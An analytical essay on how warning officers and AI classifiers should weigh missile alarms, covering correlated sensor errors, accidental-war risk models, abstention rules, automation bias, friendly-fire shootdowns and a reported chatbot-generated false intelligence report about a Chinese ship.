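A language model could be asked to make Petrov's judgement. AI systems in war games are more trigger-happy than humans, according to the introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials. This is weak evidence because the introduction includes no model names or figures.

Even a well-measured result of this kind would be weak evidence about sensor classifiers. In a typical war game, a language model reads a description of a crisis and chooses what its side should do. Oko's software had to decide whether a bright spot in an infrared image was a missile. A model might escalate too readily in a game because it gives too little weight to the harm of war, but that wouldn't show how often a classifier mistakes sunlight for a missile. Likewise, a leader, human or machine, could have a classifier with an excellent record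 and still be far too ready to launch.

One of the guests, Chris McGuire, argues that AI will greatly benefit early warning and detection, and that only the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. Petrov's task fell between detection and that decision, because he had to judge how much to trust a classifier. Under McGuire's division, a machine could take over much of Petrov's job.

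In a direct test, researchers would give a language model an alert marked "highest" reliability and ask for the probability of a real attack. They would then vary the number of missiles, the age of the system, its record of false alarms and the state of relations between the two countries. If the model used this information well, its answers would change roughly as Bayes' rule requires. If they stayed near 99% throughout, the model would just be copying the alert's reliability rating. The test would need an invented setting, because a model trained on accounts of Petrov may recognise the five missiles and new satellite system and give the right answer from memory.

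## How much do independent sensors reduce the error?

The five launch reports that reached Petrov came from one satellite, so a single optical effect, such as sunlight on clouds, could produce all of them. A radar report would have given him more information, because sunlight on clouds does not create a radar echo. American warning officers use the same principle, called dual phenomenology, when they wait for radars to confirm what the infrared satellites have detected. How much this reduces false alarms depends on how often the same cause produces false detections in both types of sensor.

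### When likelihood ratios multiply

Write *E*₁ for a satellite alarm and *E*₂ for a radar alarm. The likelihood ratio of the two together is

P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | *A*) / P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | no *A*) = [P(*E*₁ | *A*) / P(*E*₁ | no *A*)] × [P(*E*₂ | *A* and *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | no *A* and *E*₁)].

The second bracket measures what the radar alarm adds once officers know about the satellite alarm. It equals the radar's likelihood ratio if the sensors' errors are independent given whether an attack is under way. Independence here means that a false satellite alarm does not make a false radar alarm more likely, and a satellite that misses an attack does not make the radar more likely to miss it.

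The alarms can still be correlated overall, since a real attack sets off both. The psychologist Ward Edwards gave a similar example in a report for the US Air Force, *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (1966). Cancelled leave in the Russian army and the recall of Russian diplomats tend to occur together because a coming war would cause both. That correlation does not weaken either piece of evidence, so an analyst can multiply their likelihood ratios. Multiplying them gives the wrong answer when something other than the truth of the hypothesis links the evidence, such as a fault that affects two sensors.

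The detector in the earlier worked example has a likelihood ratio of 999. Two such detectors with independent errors have a combined ratio of about 998,000 when both raise an alarm. On an ordinary day, under the 1% assumption, the second alarm raises the probability of attack from 2.7% to 96%. Requiring both alarms also doubles the miss rate, from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the system now misses a real attack if either sensor fails to detect it.

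### A cause that fools both sensors

If each sensor errs once in 1,000 looks, and 1% of its errors come from a cause that makes both sensors err, that cause produces 10 joint errors per million looks. The remaining errors coincide by chance about once per million looks. The sensors therefore err together about 11 times per million looks, compared with once if their errors were independent. The table is again based on one look a day.

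| Share of errors with a common cause | Joint errors per million looks | Likelihood ratio of two alarms | Chance of attack, ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 998,000 | 96% |
| 1% | 11 | 90,900 | 71% |
| 10% | 101 | 9,900 | 21% |
| All | 1,000 | 998 | 2.7% |

A third sensor adds almost nothing if the same cause fools it too. In the 1% row, it would reduce joint errors only from 11 to 10 per million, and its alarm would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. *NC3 is there a ghost in the machine* (2018) summarises a 1987 work by Carter that reached the same conclusion: redundant sensors are very unlikely to give false reports together, but a common failure mode may make the system defeat itself.

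Each sensor errs once in 1,000 looks in every row, so engineers cannot tell which row applies by examining each sensor's record separately. They have to compare the times of the errors. The radar would err at the same moment as about one in every 1,000 satellite false alarms if the errors were independent, and about 11 if 1% had a common cause. Collecting 1,000 satellite false alarms would take about a million looks.

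Satellites and radars detect missiles in different ways, but their data may later pass through the same equipment. According to Marsh, the northern radars that confirmed land-based missiles in the 1985 system sent data only to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the other three main command posts. Those posts therefore depended on NORAD's computers for radar confirmation of a land-based attack. In 1979, one computer error had already put the same false missiles from a simulated attack on four sets of screens.

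A single harmless rocket can also trigger both sensors, because the satellite correctly detects its exhaust and the radar correctly tracks it. Dual phenomenology helps officers tell launches from reflections and equipment faults, but they still need the rocket's path, the number of rockets and any advance notice to tell a test from an attack.

### Models that learned from the same data

A designer could train one classifier on infrared data and another on radar data, then multiply their likelihood ratios. The sensors would use different physics, but the classifiers might learn from the same simulated attacks, or use the same software to clean and time-stamp the data. If the simulation left out a type of decoy, both classifiers could misclassify it. With a likelihood ratio of 999 each, the combined system would calculate a 96% chance of attack after two alarms on an ordinary day. If a tenth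 of the errors had a common cause, the correct figure would be 21%.

No public figures appear to exist for how often such models would err together in missile warning. There is evidence from weather forecasting, where the AI models mentioned earlier tended to make errors on the same events, even when they came from different developers.

A single model trained on both kinds of data could learn which errors coincide, if the data contained enough examples. But a million quiet looks would supply only 11 joint errors, all from causes that had already occurred. Engineers could study joint misses only in simulation. They could make the sensors less likely to err together by writing separate software for each one, or by replacing one classifier with a check based on the physics of missile flight.

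### When the error rates are uncertain

In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck treat attack warning as a problem in Bayesian updating, in which each signal changes the degree of belief in an attack. The elements of the problem are whether an attack is under way, whether a sensor gives a signal, and whether leaders act. The sensors' error rates are also uncertain, because analysts have little evidence from which to estimate them. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck call this uncertainty epistemic and distinguish it from uncertainty about the attack itself. They then consider how to include epistemic uncertainty in the calculation and how much it should affect a decision that could start an accidental nuclear war.

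In an invented example, analysts believe that each of two sensors errs on one day in 10,000, but they allow a 1% chance that some unrecognised condition has raised both rates to one day in ten. The average error rate for each sensor is then about 1.1 in 1,000. Squaring that average gives 1.2 joint errors per million days, but the correct average is 100, almost all of it from the unrecognised condition. Two alarms on an ordinary day would therefore mean a 21% chance of attack, about the same as if a tenth of the errors had a common cause. Analysts need only the average error rate to interpret a single alarm, but to interpret two they also need to know how far the rates could rise together.

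An earlier model, in Paté‐Cornell and Neu's *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (1985), covered the whole chain from sensors to weapons. They compared four policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. For each, they proposed a way to calculate the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that the United States would be unable to respond, either because the warning and command system malfunctioned or because the attack destroyed part of the forces. They call their analysis of how many weapons would survive "very crude", which limits what the model can show about the risks of waiting.

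### Why a crisis can lower the requirement

Waiting for a second sensor takes time. Marsh estimated that the second detection would come three to seven minutes after the system evaluated the first. That would leave the president 14 to 21 minutes to decide in an attack by land-based missiles, and zero to three minutes in an attack by submarine-launched missiles.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, assume that the United States and Russia require reports from both sensor families in normal times but from only one in a crisis. They acknowledge that experts disagree about the actual policies. By their figures, the one-sensor rule most likely gives an American leader about five more minutes for land-based missiles and three more for submarine missiles.

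According to the supplement to their study, which again follows Blair, NORAD would treat an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a positive indication of attack, because it worried that saboteurs or jamming might have caused it. Barrett and colleagues compare the strategic intelligence that made up the rest of the case for an attack to a Bayesian prior. Taken literally, these rules could have led to high confidence in an attack when no sensor had detected a missile.

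A higher base rate justifies asking for less sensor evidence, but how much less depends on the size of the increase. Two independent alarms on an ordinary day give a 96% chance of attack. For one alarm to give the same chance, the crisis must have raised the chance of attack that day from 1 in 36,500 to about 2.7%. Three weeks at that level would bring a 43% chance of war. If 1% of the sensors' errors have a common cause, the second alarm is weaker evidence, and two alarms on an ordinary day give a 71% chance of attack. One alarm would then give the same chance if the daily chance of attack were about 1 in 400.

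As Blair described it, NORAD's formula gave intelligence a fixed weight regardless of how severe the crisis was. Yet an alarm that indicates a 50% chance of attack when the daily base rate is 1 in 1,000 indicates a 91% chance when the base rate is 1 in 100. A 91% chance is ample reason to call the president, but it is still below the 99% launch threshold in the earlier example.

A president could also count the crisis twice. If a "high confidence" report already takes the crisis into account, a president may wrongly assume it means that two sensors agree, then adjust for the crisis again. On the day with a 1 in 100 base rate, that mistake would raise the estimated probability of an attack from 91% to 99.99%.

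The rule for lost sensors is much harder to justify. Barrett and colleagues suggest that outages were about as frequent as missile display conferences. If there were 100 outages a year and nobody could quickly explain ten of them, an unexplained outage would have a likelihood ratio of at most 36.5, even if every attack began with one. That is far below the 999 for an alarm. On the day with a 1 in 100 base rate, an unexplained outage would raise the probability of attack to at most 27%.

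Russian procedures may handle a missing sensor more carefully. Barrett and colleagues cite an account in which radar data alone can support a "missile attack" signal, but the criteria for identifying targets may be stricter and the tracking time longer. The extra radar evidence would partly replace the satellite report, though collecting it would leave less time to decide.

### False alarms that overlap

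Two sensors can also give false reports at the same time by chance, because of unrelated faults. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott studied this danger in the 1980s, along with the danger that the time to decide would run out before an alarm was resolved.

If alarms arrive at random at a rate of λ a year and each lasts *d* years, a new alarm begins while another is unresolved about λ²*d* times a year. With 99 serious alarms a year, close to the American rate in 1979 and 1980, and an assumed ten minutes to resolve each one, that is

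99² × 10 / 525,600 = 0.19,

or about once in five years. Doubling the number of alarms would make overlaps four times as frequent. At 255 alarms a year, the highest American count from 1977 to 1983, there would be more than one overlap a year.

Ten minutes may be too long an estimate of the average resolution time. Barrett and colleagues used earlier work by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott to estimate it at one to six minutes, most likely 3.5. At 3.5 minutes, an overlap occurs about once in 15 years.

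The definition of an alarm matters far more. Marsh would count only about two false alarms a year, and at that rate overlaps occur about once in 13,000 years. Marsh also objected to the assumption that an unresolved alarm would automatically lead to a launch, since people assess the data at every stage.

Alarms that overlap by chance would count as confirmation only if they came from different types of sensor and seemed to show the same attack. However, missile tests and periods of equipment trouble cause alarms to cluster, so overlaps will be more common than the formula predicts.

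### Estimating the yearly risk of accidental war

Barrett and colleagues combined alarms, crises and leaders' decisions in a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. In their tree, the accident is a launch by the United States or Russia in response to a mistaken warning of attack. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own, and an AND gate joins conditions that must all hold.

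The model treats mistaken warnings as a Poisson process, which means that they occur independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is *x* a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−*x*). Rates add at an OR gate. At an AND gate, the rate of warnings is multiplied by the probability of each further condition:

*x* = Σ *x*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ₁ × *p*ᵢ₂ × …

Here *x*ᵢ is the rate of one type of warning. The *p* terms are the chances that a warning of that type passes each later stage, such as promotion to a missile attack conference and a decision to launch. The three types of warning are alarms serious enough for a threat assessment conference, smaller alarms that remain unresolved during a crisis, and nuclear terrorism mistaken for an attack by the other country.

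The probability that an alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average resolution time. If *y* is 3.5 minutes, only 0.3% of alarms outlast the roughly 20 minutes available for land-based missiles, but 40% outlast the 3.25 minutes available for submarine-launched missiles.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% |
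| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days |
| Alarm rates in each country | American rates from 1977 to 1983 |
| Chance of launch after a mistaken missile attack conference, low tension | 33% on average |
| The same chance during a crisis | 50% on average |

The last two inputs have almost no data behind them. For an event that has never happened in *n* opportunities, the model gives each probability *p* a weight of (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*, so the average probability is 1/(*n* + 2). Barrett and colleagues counted one opportunity during low tension, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and none during a crisis. For low tension, the average probability that leaders would launch is therefore one in three. If the true probability were one in 100, the risk from low-tension periods would be about 33 times smaller.

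They ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from these ranges. In one version leaders might launch at any time, and in the other only during a crisis. The table gives the estimated annual chance of an accidental war.

| | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if one country moves its submarines away | 0.5% | 0.1% |
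| Median if both do | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if one country lowers its alert level half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Median if both do | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The upper end of the range is 350 times the lower end in the first version and 5,000 times in the second. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. They note that 37 years without such a war would count against a mean estimate above 8% a year. Their estimates are consistent with that record, but much lower estimates would be too.

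Moving missile submarines away from the other country's coast would give that country's officers more time to resolve an alarm. They would have to believe that the submarines had moved, and they might still fear a surprise return. The result for lowered alert follows almost directly from the assumption that no alarm leads to a launch while alert is lowered. Barrett and colleagues also assume that neither side can tell when the other has lowered its alert. If one side learned to tell, the policy could make a first strike more tempting.

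The model treats most inputs as uncorrelated, which may understate the danger in a crisis. It uses the same alarm rates in calm and crisis, but a real crisis could bring more alarms and make them take longer to resolve. On the other hand, Barrett and colleagues think they may have overstated the danger by overestimating the chances of a crisis and of nuclear terrorism.

### Gathering evidence until time runs out

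With a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, officers can decide after each reading whether to take another, instead of fixing the number in advance. Let α be the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of a miss. Officers multiply the likelihood ratios of successive readings. They conclude that there is an attack if the product reaches about (1 − β)/α, and that there is none if it falls to about β/(1 − α). Otherwise, they take another reading.

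The earlier sensor's readings average 0 when all is quiet and 3 in a real event. With α at one in a million and β at one in 1,000, the limits are about 999,000 and 0.001. At one reading a minute, the test takes about four minutes on average in a real event and about two when all is quiet. A test with a fixed number of readings would need seven for the same error rates.

The saving is an average, and some cases take longer. About half of real events would still be between the limits after three readings, and about 10% after five. If submarine missiles were on the way, officers might have to decide before the test finished. On a day with a 1% chance of attack, the earlier example required a likelihood ratio of 9,900 for a launch. After three readings, one real attack in five would not have reached that ratio.

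The two limits should move closer together as the deadline approaches, because less time remains for new evidence to change the decision. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* analyses a similar choice for an intelligence analyst, who can alert a leader now or wait for more signals. The better choice depends partly on how fast the crisis is developing.

Wald's basic test also assumes that readings are independent of one another, given whether an attack is under way. If a single reflection of sunlight lasted several minutes, the test would count each reading of it as new evidence, which could push the product of the likelihood ratios past the upper limit. One radar reading may therefore be better evidence than several more readings from the satellite.

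### People judge the evidence and a machine combines it

Sensors cannot supply every likelihood ratio. Edwards imagined the Soviet Union launching 25 reconnaissance satellites in three days. No calculation alone could show how likely such launches would be if the Soviet Union planned to attack within the hour. He proposed that experts judge the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence and that a computer combine their judgements by Bayes' rule. A commander could overrule a plainly absurd result.

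His reason for this division of labour was that people are poor at combining evidence. In one experiment, participants saw poker chips drawn from a bag and estimated the probability that one of two colours was more common in it. When the draws justified more than 99.99% certainty, they estimated 80 to 90%.

Edwards then tested the proposal in a simulated warning centre set in 1975. Thirty-four students worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 reports from radars, spies and photographic satellites. One group judged likelihood ratios for a computer to combine. The other groups combined the evidence themselves and gave odds, probabilities or the price of insurance against war. When the first group's judgements produced odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a war, the other groups' odds were between 1.9 to 1 and 4.6 to 1.

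The scenarios had no correct answers, so this result shows only that the computer drew stronger conclusions. In a separate laboratory task with known answers, the method came close to the ideal calculation, though its conclusions were sometimes too strong and sometimes too weak. The warning experiment also avoided the problem of common causes, because the researchers chose reports that were mostly unrelated to one another.

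Edwards knew that experts would have to judge some reports in light of earlier ones. But he thought that analysts could often ignore such links in data from technical sensors, including the radar network that had mistaken the moon for missiles in 1960. That advice looks doubtful because one fault can produce many sensor reports. He also found that participants gave weaker judgements when they could see the computer's running odds, so he recommended hiding the odds. Experts would still need to see the earlier reports to notice a common cause. If they missed one, the computer's multiplication would give the mistake its full effect, whereas people combining the evidence in their heads would probably underreact and so offset part of it.

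## Does passing doubtful cases to a person solve the problem?

Edwards wanted people to judge the evidence and a computer to combine it. In a more common design, the machine decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person. Engineers use the term "abstention" for the machine's option to give no verdict. Abstention reduces errors only if the machine's confidence is lower in the cases it gets wrong, and if the person judges the cases they receive better than the machine would.

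### Chow's rule

Referring a case has a cost, because the person takes time and may also be wrong. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits a 1970 paper by Chow with working out when that cost is worth paying. If *p* is the posterior probability of an attack and *r* is the cost of a referral, the system should refer a case when

*r* < *p* × C(miss) and *r* < (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm).

The expected loss from answering "no attack" is the probability of an attack times the loss from missing one. The expected loss from answering "attack" is the probability that there is no attack times the loss from a false alarm. The system should refer a case to a person only if both expected losses are greater than the loss from a referral. If either error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of 0.1, the system should refer every case in which the probability of an attack is between 10% and 90%.

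The next table uses the earlier costs for a launch, 100 units for a false alarm and 1 unit for a miss.

| Cost of a referral | Refer when the chance of attack is |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% to 99.95% |
| 0.2 | 20% to 99.8% |
| 0.8 | 80% to 99.2% |
| 1 | Never |

Referring a case to a person means waiting, which becomes more harmful as the deadline approaches. The range of cases worth referring therefore shrinks, and by the last minutes there may be none left. The best answer is then "no attack" whenever the probability of an attack is below the 99% launch threshold, so under this rule a lack of time to check is not a reason to launch.

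The person's expected mistakes also count toward *r*. If officers simply repeat the machine's best guess, a referral leads to the same mistakes as the machine's own answer and also loses time, so it is never worthwhile.

### The risk–coverage curve

Coverage is the share of cases in which a system gives a verdict, and risk is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. A risk–coverage curve shows how risk changes as the system abstains more often. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 cases and ranks them by its confidence. The table gives invented results for familiar data and for data from changed conditions.

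| Cases the system decides | Errors, familiar data | Risk | Errors, changed data | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 300 | 30% |
| Most confident 800 | 32 | 4% | 246 | 30.8% |
| Most confident 600 | 12 | 2% | 188 | 31.3% |
| Most confident 400 | 4 | 1% | 128 | 32% |
| Most confident 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 66 | 33% |

On familiar data, referring the least confident fifth of cases to a person halves the error rate on the rest. It also gives the lowest total loss if an error counts as 1 unit and a referral as 0.15. Out of 1,000 cases, the 32 remaining errors and 200 referrals add up to 62 units, compared with 80 for no referrals and 72 for referring two fifths.

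Designers can set the confidence threshold to meet a target risk. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv that does this with a guaranteed upper bound on the risk, calculated from the number of errors in a labelled sample. The bound applies to later cases only if they come from the same source as the sample.

On the changed data, the system is wrong slightly more often when it is confident than when it is unsure. Referring the unsure cases to a person therefore removes the system's more accurate verdicts and raises the error rate among those that remain. The officers who receive the referrals get no sign that the system is wrong more often on the cases they never see.

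### When the errors are confident

The same pattern has appeared in recent tests of real systems. Lehmann and colleagues, whose work on satellite images and artificial cloud was described earlier, also tried abstaining on the 10% of images with the lowest confidence. As the distortion grew, the gain in accuracy fell to zero, and for the most overconfident networks, abstaining lowered accuracy. They concluded that the networks' confidence could not be used to detect that conditions had changed.

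*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports a similar decline on artificial data and on cancer images from a different hospital system. As conditions moved further from the training data, the classifiers fell further short of the best possible choice of cases to refer. Temperature scaling improved calibration but did not close this gap. When a detector has only two possible answers, temperature scaling doesn't change how it ranks cases by confidence, so the same cases go to a person. Averaging several networks helped because it changed the ranking.

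A system may also stay confident when it has less evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested Google's Gemini on questions about videos. When the researchers cut the number of frames to a third, the model's confidence changed only modestly. Its more confident answers were still more often right, so a risk–coverage curve alone would not have shown the problem. An early-warning network that lost some of its satellites could have the same weakness.

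Theoretical results on abstention in general are more encouraging. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) reviews proofs that a classifier can keep some guarantees when conditions change arbitrarily, if it may abstain. Some of these methods reject individual inputs, and others may reject a whole new set of data. The guarantees require a better signal for when to abstain than the classifier's confidence, and after a large change in conditions the classifier may be able to decide few cases. A missile warning system could then pass all the data from a real attack to the officers on duty.

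A rule that referred only low-confidence alerts to a person would not have sent Petrov the false alert of 1983, because the Soviet system gave it the highest reliability. Designers can add a separate flag for unfamiliar inputs, but it is subject to the false flags and misses described earlier.

### People who look for something rare

A person who receives the referrals has to stay alert for an event that almost never happens. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

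Following the expected-cost rule would produce some of this increase. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold rises as the event becomes rarer. With the best threshold for each of the same three base rates, the earlier sensor with two overlapping curves would miss 7%, 22% and 51% of events. So the volunteers' higher miss rate was not in itself irrational. It becomes dangerous when a miss is far worse than a second look, as with a bomb in a suitcase.

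The figures do not apply directly to missile-warning crews, who mostly judge tracks that a computer has already picked out. But the crews' base rate is about one real missile event in 1,200, far lower than one in a hundred.

Airports try to keep screeners alert by inserting images of fake weapons among those of real bags. Warning centres can run simulated attacks for the same purpose, but in November 1979 simulated data reached the live screens and caused a false alarm.

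### How the record of alarms shapes trust

When nearly every alarm turns out to be false, operators also learn to see careful checking as a waste of effort. By the earlier calculation, crews using the Space Force's new filter would still see about 240 false tracks for each real one. An operator who dismissed every track without looking would be right more than 99.5% of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, call the tendency to reject good automated advice algorithm aversion. They cite evidence that people distrust a system more after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme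 stress, rejected that identification.

Reliable systems bring the opposite problem, automation bias, where people rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who rarely see the system make a mistake have less reason to keep checking it.

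A good record can be misleading when attacks are rare. The detector in the worked example gives a false alarm about once every 2.7 years, so an officer on a two-year posting may never see one. The first alarm would be very convincing to that officer, yet under the 1% assumption the chance of a real attack would be only 2.7%.

Cutting false alarms is still worthwhile, but officers' trust may rise faster than the evidence justifies. Officers need to know the estimated chance that an alarm is real, because they won't have used the system long enough to learn it from experience.

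### Experiments with military advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested how much 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, relied on advice when identifying aircraft as friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

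Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Reliance on the AI depended on how familiar they were with AI in general. After adjustment for other factors, the chance of changing an answer was 19% among the least familiar, 29% in the middle and 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people with a little knowledge of AI are overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

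Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, which is little better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an extensively tested adviser. The study is therefore stronger evidence about who relies on AI than about how often they rely on it too much.

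Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Agree minus disagree that AI is more accurate than humans | −6.9 points | +26.6 points |

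The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Neither factor had a significant effect on comparable members of the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, perhaps because of their training.

A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the cadets were much better at the task, so they needed less advice. The two surveys were also three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed theirs. Most importantly, the cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, so it cannot show how an officer's trust would change over months of false alarms.

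Kahn and colleagues also cite research on reducing automation bias. The best designs prompt users to question the machine's output and check it independently, whereas some kinds of explanation can increase misplaced trust. A warning officer could check independently by looking at the sensor data and recording a judgement before seeing the machine's score.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and, about ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

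Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures. The automated tracking and the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy targets both failed, and established practice favoured the automated settings. Operators were present, but the organisation had taught them to treat the machine's output as the default.

The system gave a definite classification when referring the case for checking would have been more useful. The people at the battery had very little time, and holding fire against a real missile could have killed them. Under Chow's rule, both conditions make referral less likely, even though the friendly aircraft nearby made a false alarm very dangerous.

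In a similar case in December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 after mistaking it for a cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ship's group with drones and missiles that day, so the base rate of real threats was high. A high base rate justifies firing on less evidence, but doing so puts friendly aircraft at greater risk.

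### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes the best-known recent case. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

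Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest account of how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard intelligence report format. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

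The evidence comes from unnamed sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites four of them for the move to intercept the ship, and two for the detail that armed personnel were preparing to board. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the cargo information originated, did not respond to CNN. One source's claim that the report "almost started a war" is a judgement about how China would have responded to a boarding that never happened.

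Three Democratic senators asked for inspector general investigations, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released did not independently establish the failures. Two House Democrats also cited the incident when they asked the White House for a briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Both requests rely on public reports, so they add no new evidence.

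If CNN's account is right, people were involved at every stage. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, emphasises that the model nearly misled the military while under direct human supervision. The standard format probably made later readers less likely to check the central claim, because it removed the most obvious sign that a chatbot had supplied it.

The case also shows how one error can look like agreement between sources. The chatbot used both open and secret information, but it introduced the misidentification itself, and everyone who read the report received the same mistake. More readers helped only if they went back to the evidence about the cargo. Human review did work when someone eventually examined the report, but aircraft were already in the air.

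### What the promises of human control cover

The agreement on human control mentioned earlier, which Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, was a political statement without legal force. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 includes a related statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but such resolutions do not bind states.

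These texts mainly concern the decision and its execution. A president could comply fully with the 2024 statement by deciding personally, but base that decision on a warning that software had detected, scored and summarised. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that the agreement on human control draws attention away from this problem. It warns that AI may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders, including information from conventional platforms and sensors outside the nuclear command system. The ship report also came from outside that system.

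One American rule went further. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework with National Security Memorandum 25 that prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a person from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, according to the senators' letter, so the rule's status is uncertain.

Even the wider rule would require only that a person take part, so an officer who approved every score within five seconds could satisfy it. The rule would not specify how much time that person needs, what data they must see, or how often they should catch a wrong classification in tests.

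### An AI that argues for a false alarm

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes an AI algorithm that could present reasons, during a crisis, to think an apparent attack is not happening. He cites the physicist Richard Garwin, who cautioned that early-warning technology leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". The algorithm would learn from past false alerts and check each new alert in several ways.

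His historical examples are Petrov and Leonard Perroots, an American general. During a NATO exercise in 1983, Perroots recommended against raising American readiness when parts of the Soviet forces went on higher alert. An official review later called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Perroots was responding to Soviet military activity, not to sensor reports of incoming missiles. Petrov's case fits the proposal better because he had specific reasons to doubt his system.

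The proposal has the same problem as a threshold tuned on past alarms, because a model that always produced arguments for a false alarm would have a perfect record. Sankaran does not discuss the risk that such a system would treat a real attack as a false alarm.

How much officers should trust a reassuring argument depends on how often the system would produce an equally convincing one during a real attack. Suppose the system produces a convincing argument in 95% of false alarms, and the probability of attack is 50% before officers hear it.

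| Convincing case during real attacks | Chance of attack after a convincing case | Chance of attack if the system finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 5% | 95% |
| 50% of the time | 34% | 91% |
| 95% of the time | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the system's argument is equally convincing whether or not an attack is under way, so it provides no evidence, though it might still persuade a frightened officer. Even the very good adviser in the first row could mislead the officer about a new kind of fault. When it finds nothing wrong with an alarm, the chance of attack rises to 95%, so a fault it could not explain would look more like a real attack.

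Wrongly dismissing some real attacks may be acceptable if the adviser prevents enough false launches. Suppose there are 1,000 alarms, each with a 99.5% chance of being real, and a false launch is 100 times as bad as a miss, so launching is still the better choice. If a miss counts as one unit of harm, the adviser prevents 400 units by stopping four of the five false launches. It adds about 100 units by talking leaders out of responding to one real attack in ten. On these figures the adviser does more good than harm as long as it dismisses fewer than about 40% of real attacks. If a false launch were only ten times as bad as a miss, that limit would fall to about 4%.

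The calculation leaves out the adversary. An enemy who knew what the adviser found reassuring could design an attack to resemble an old false alarm, perhaps by starting with only a few missiles. Waiting for the adviser's argument would also use up some of the few minutes available.

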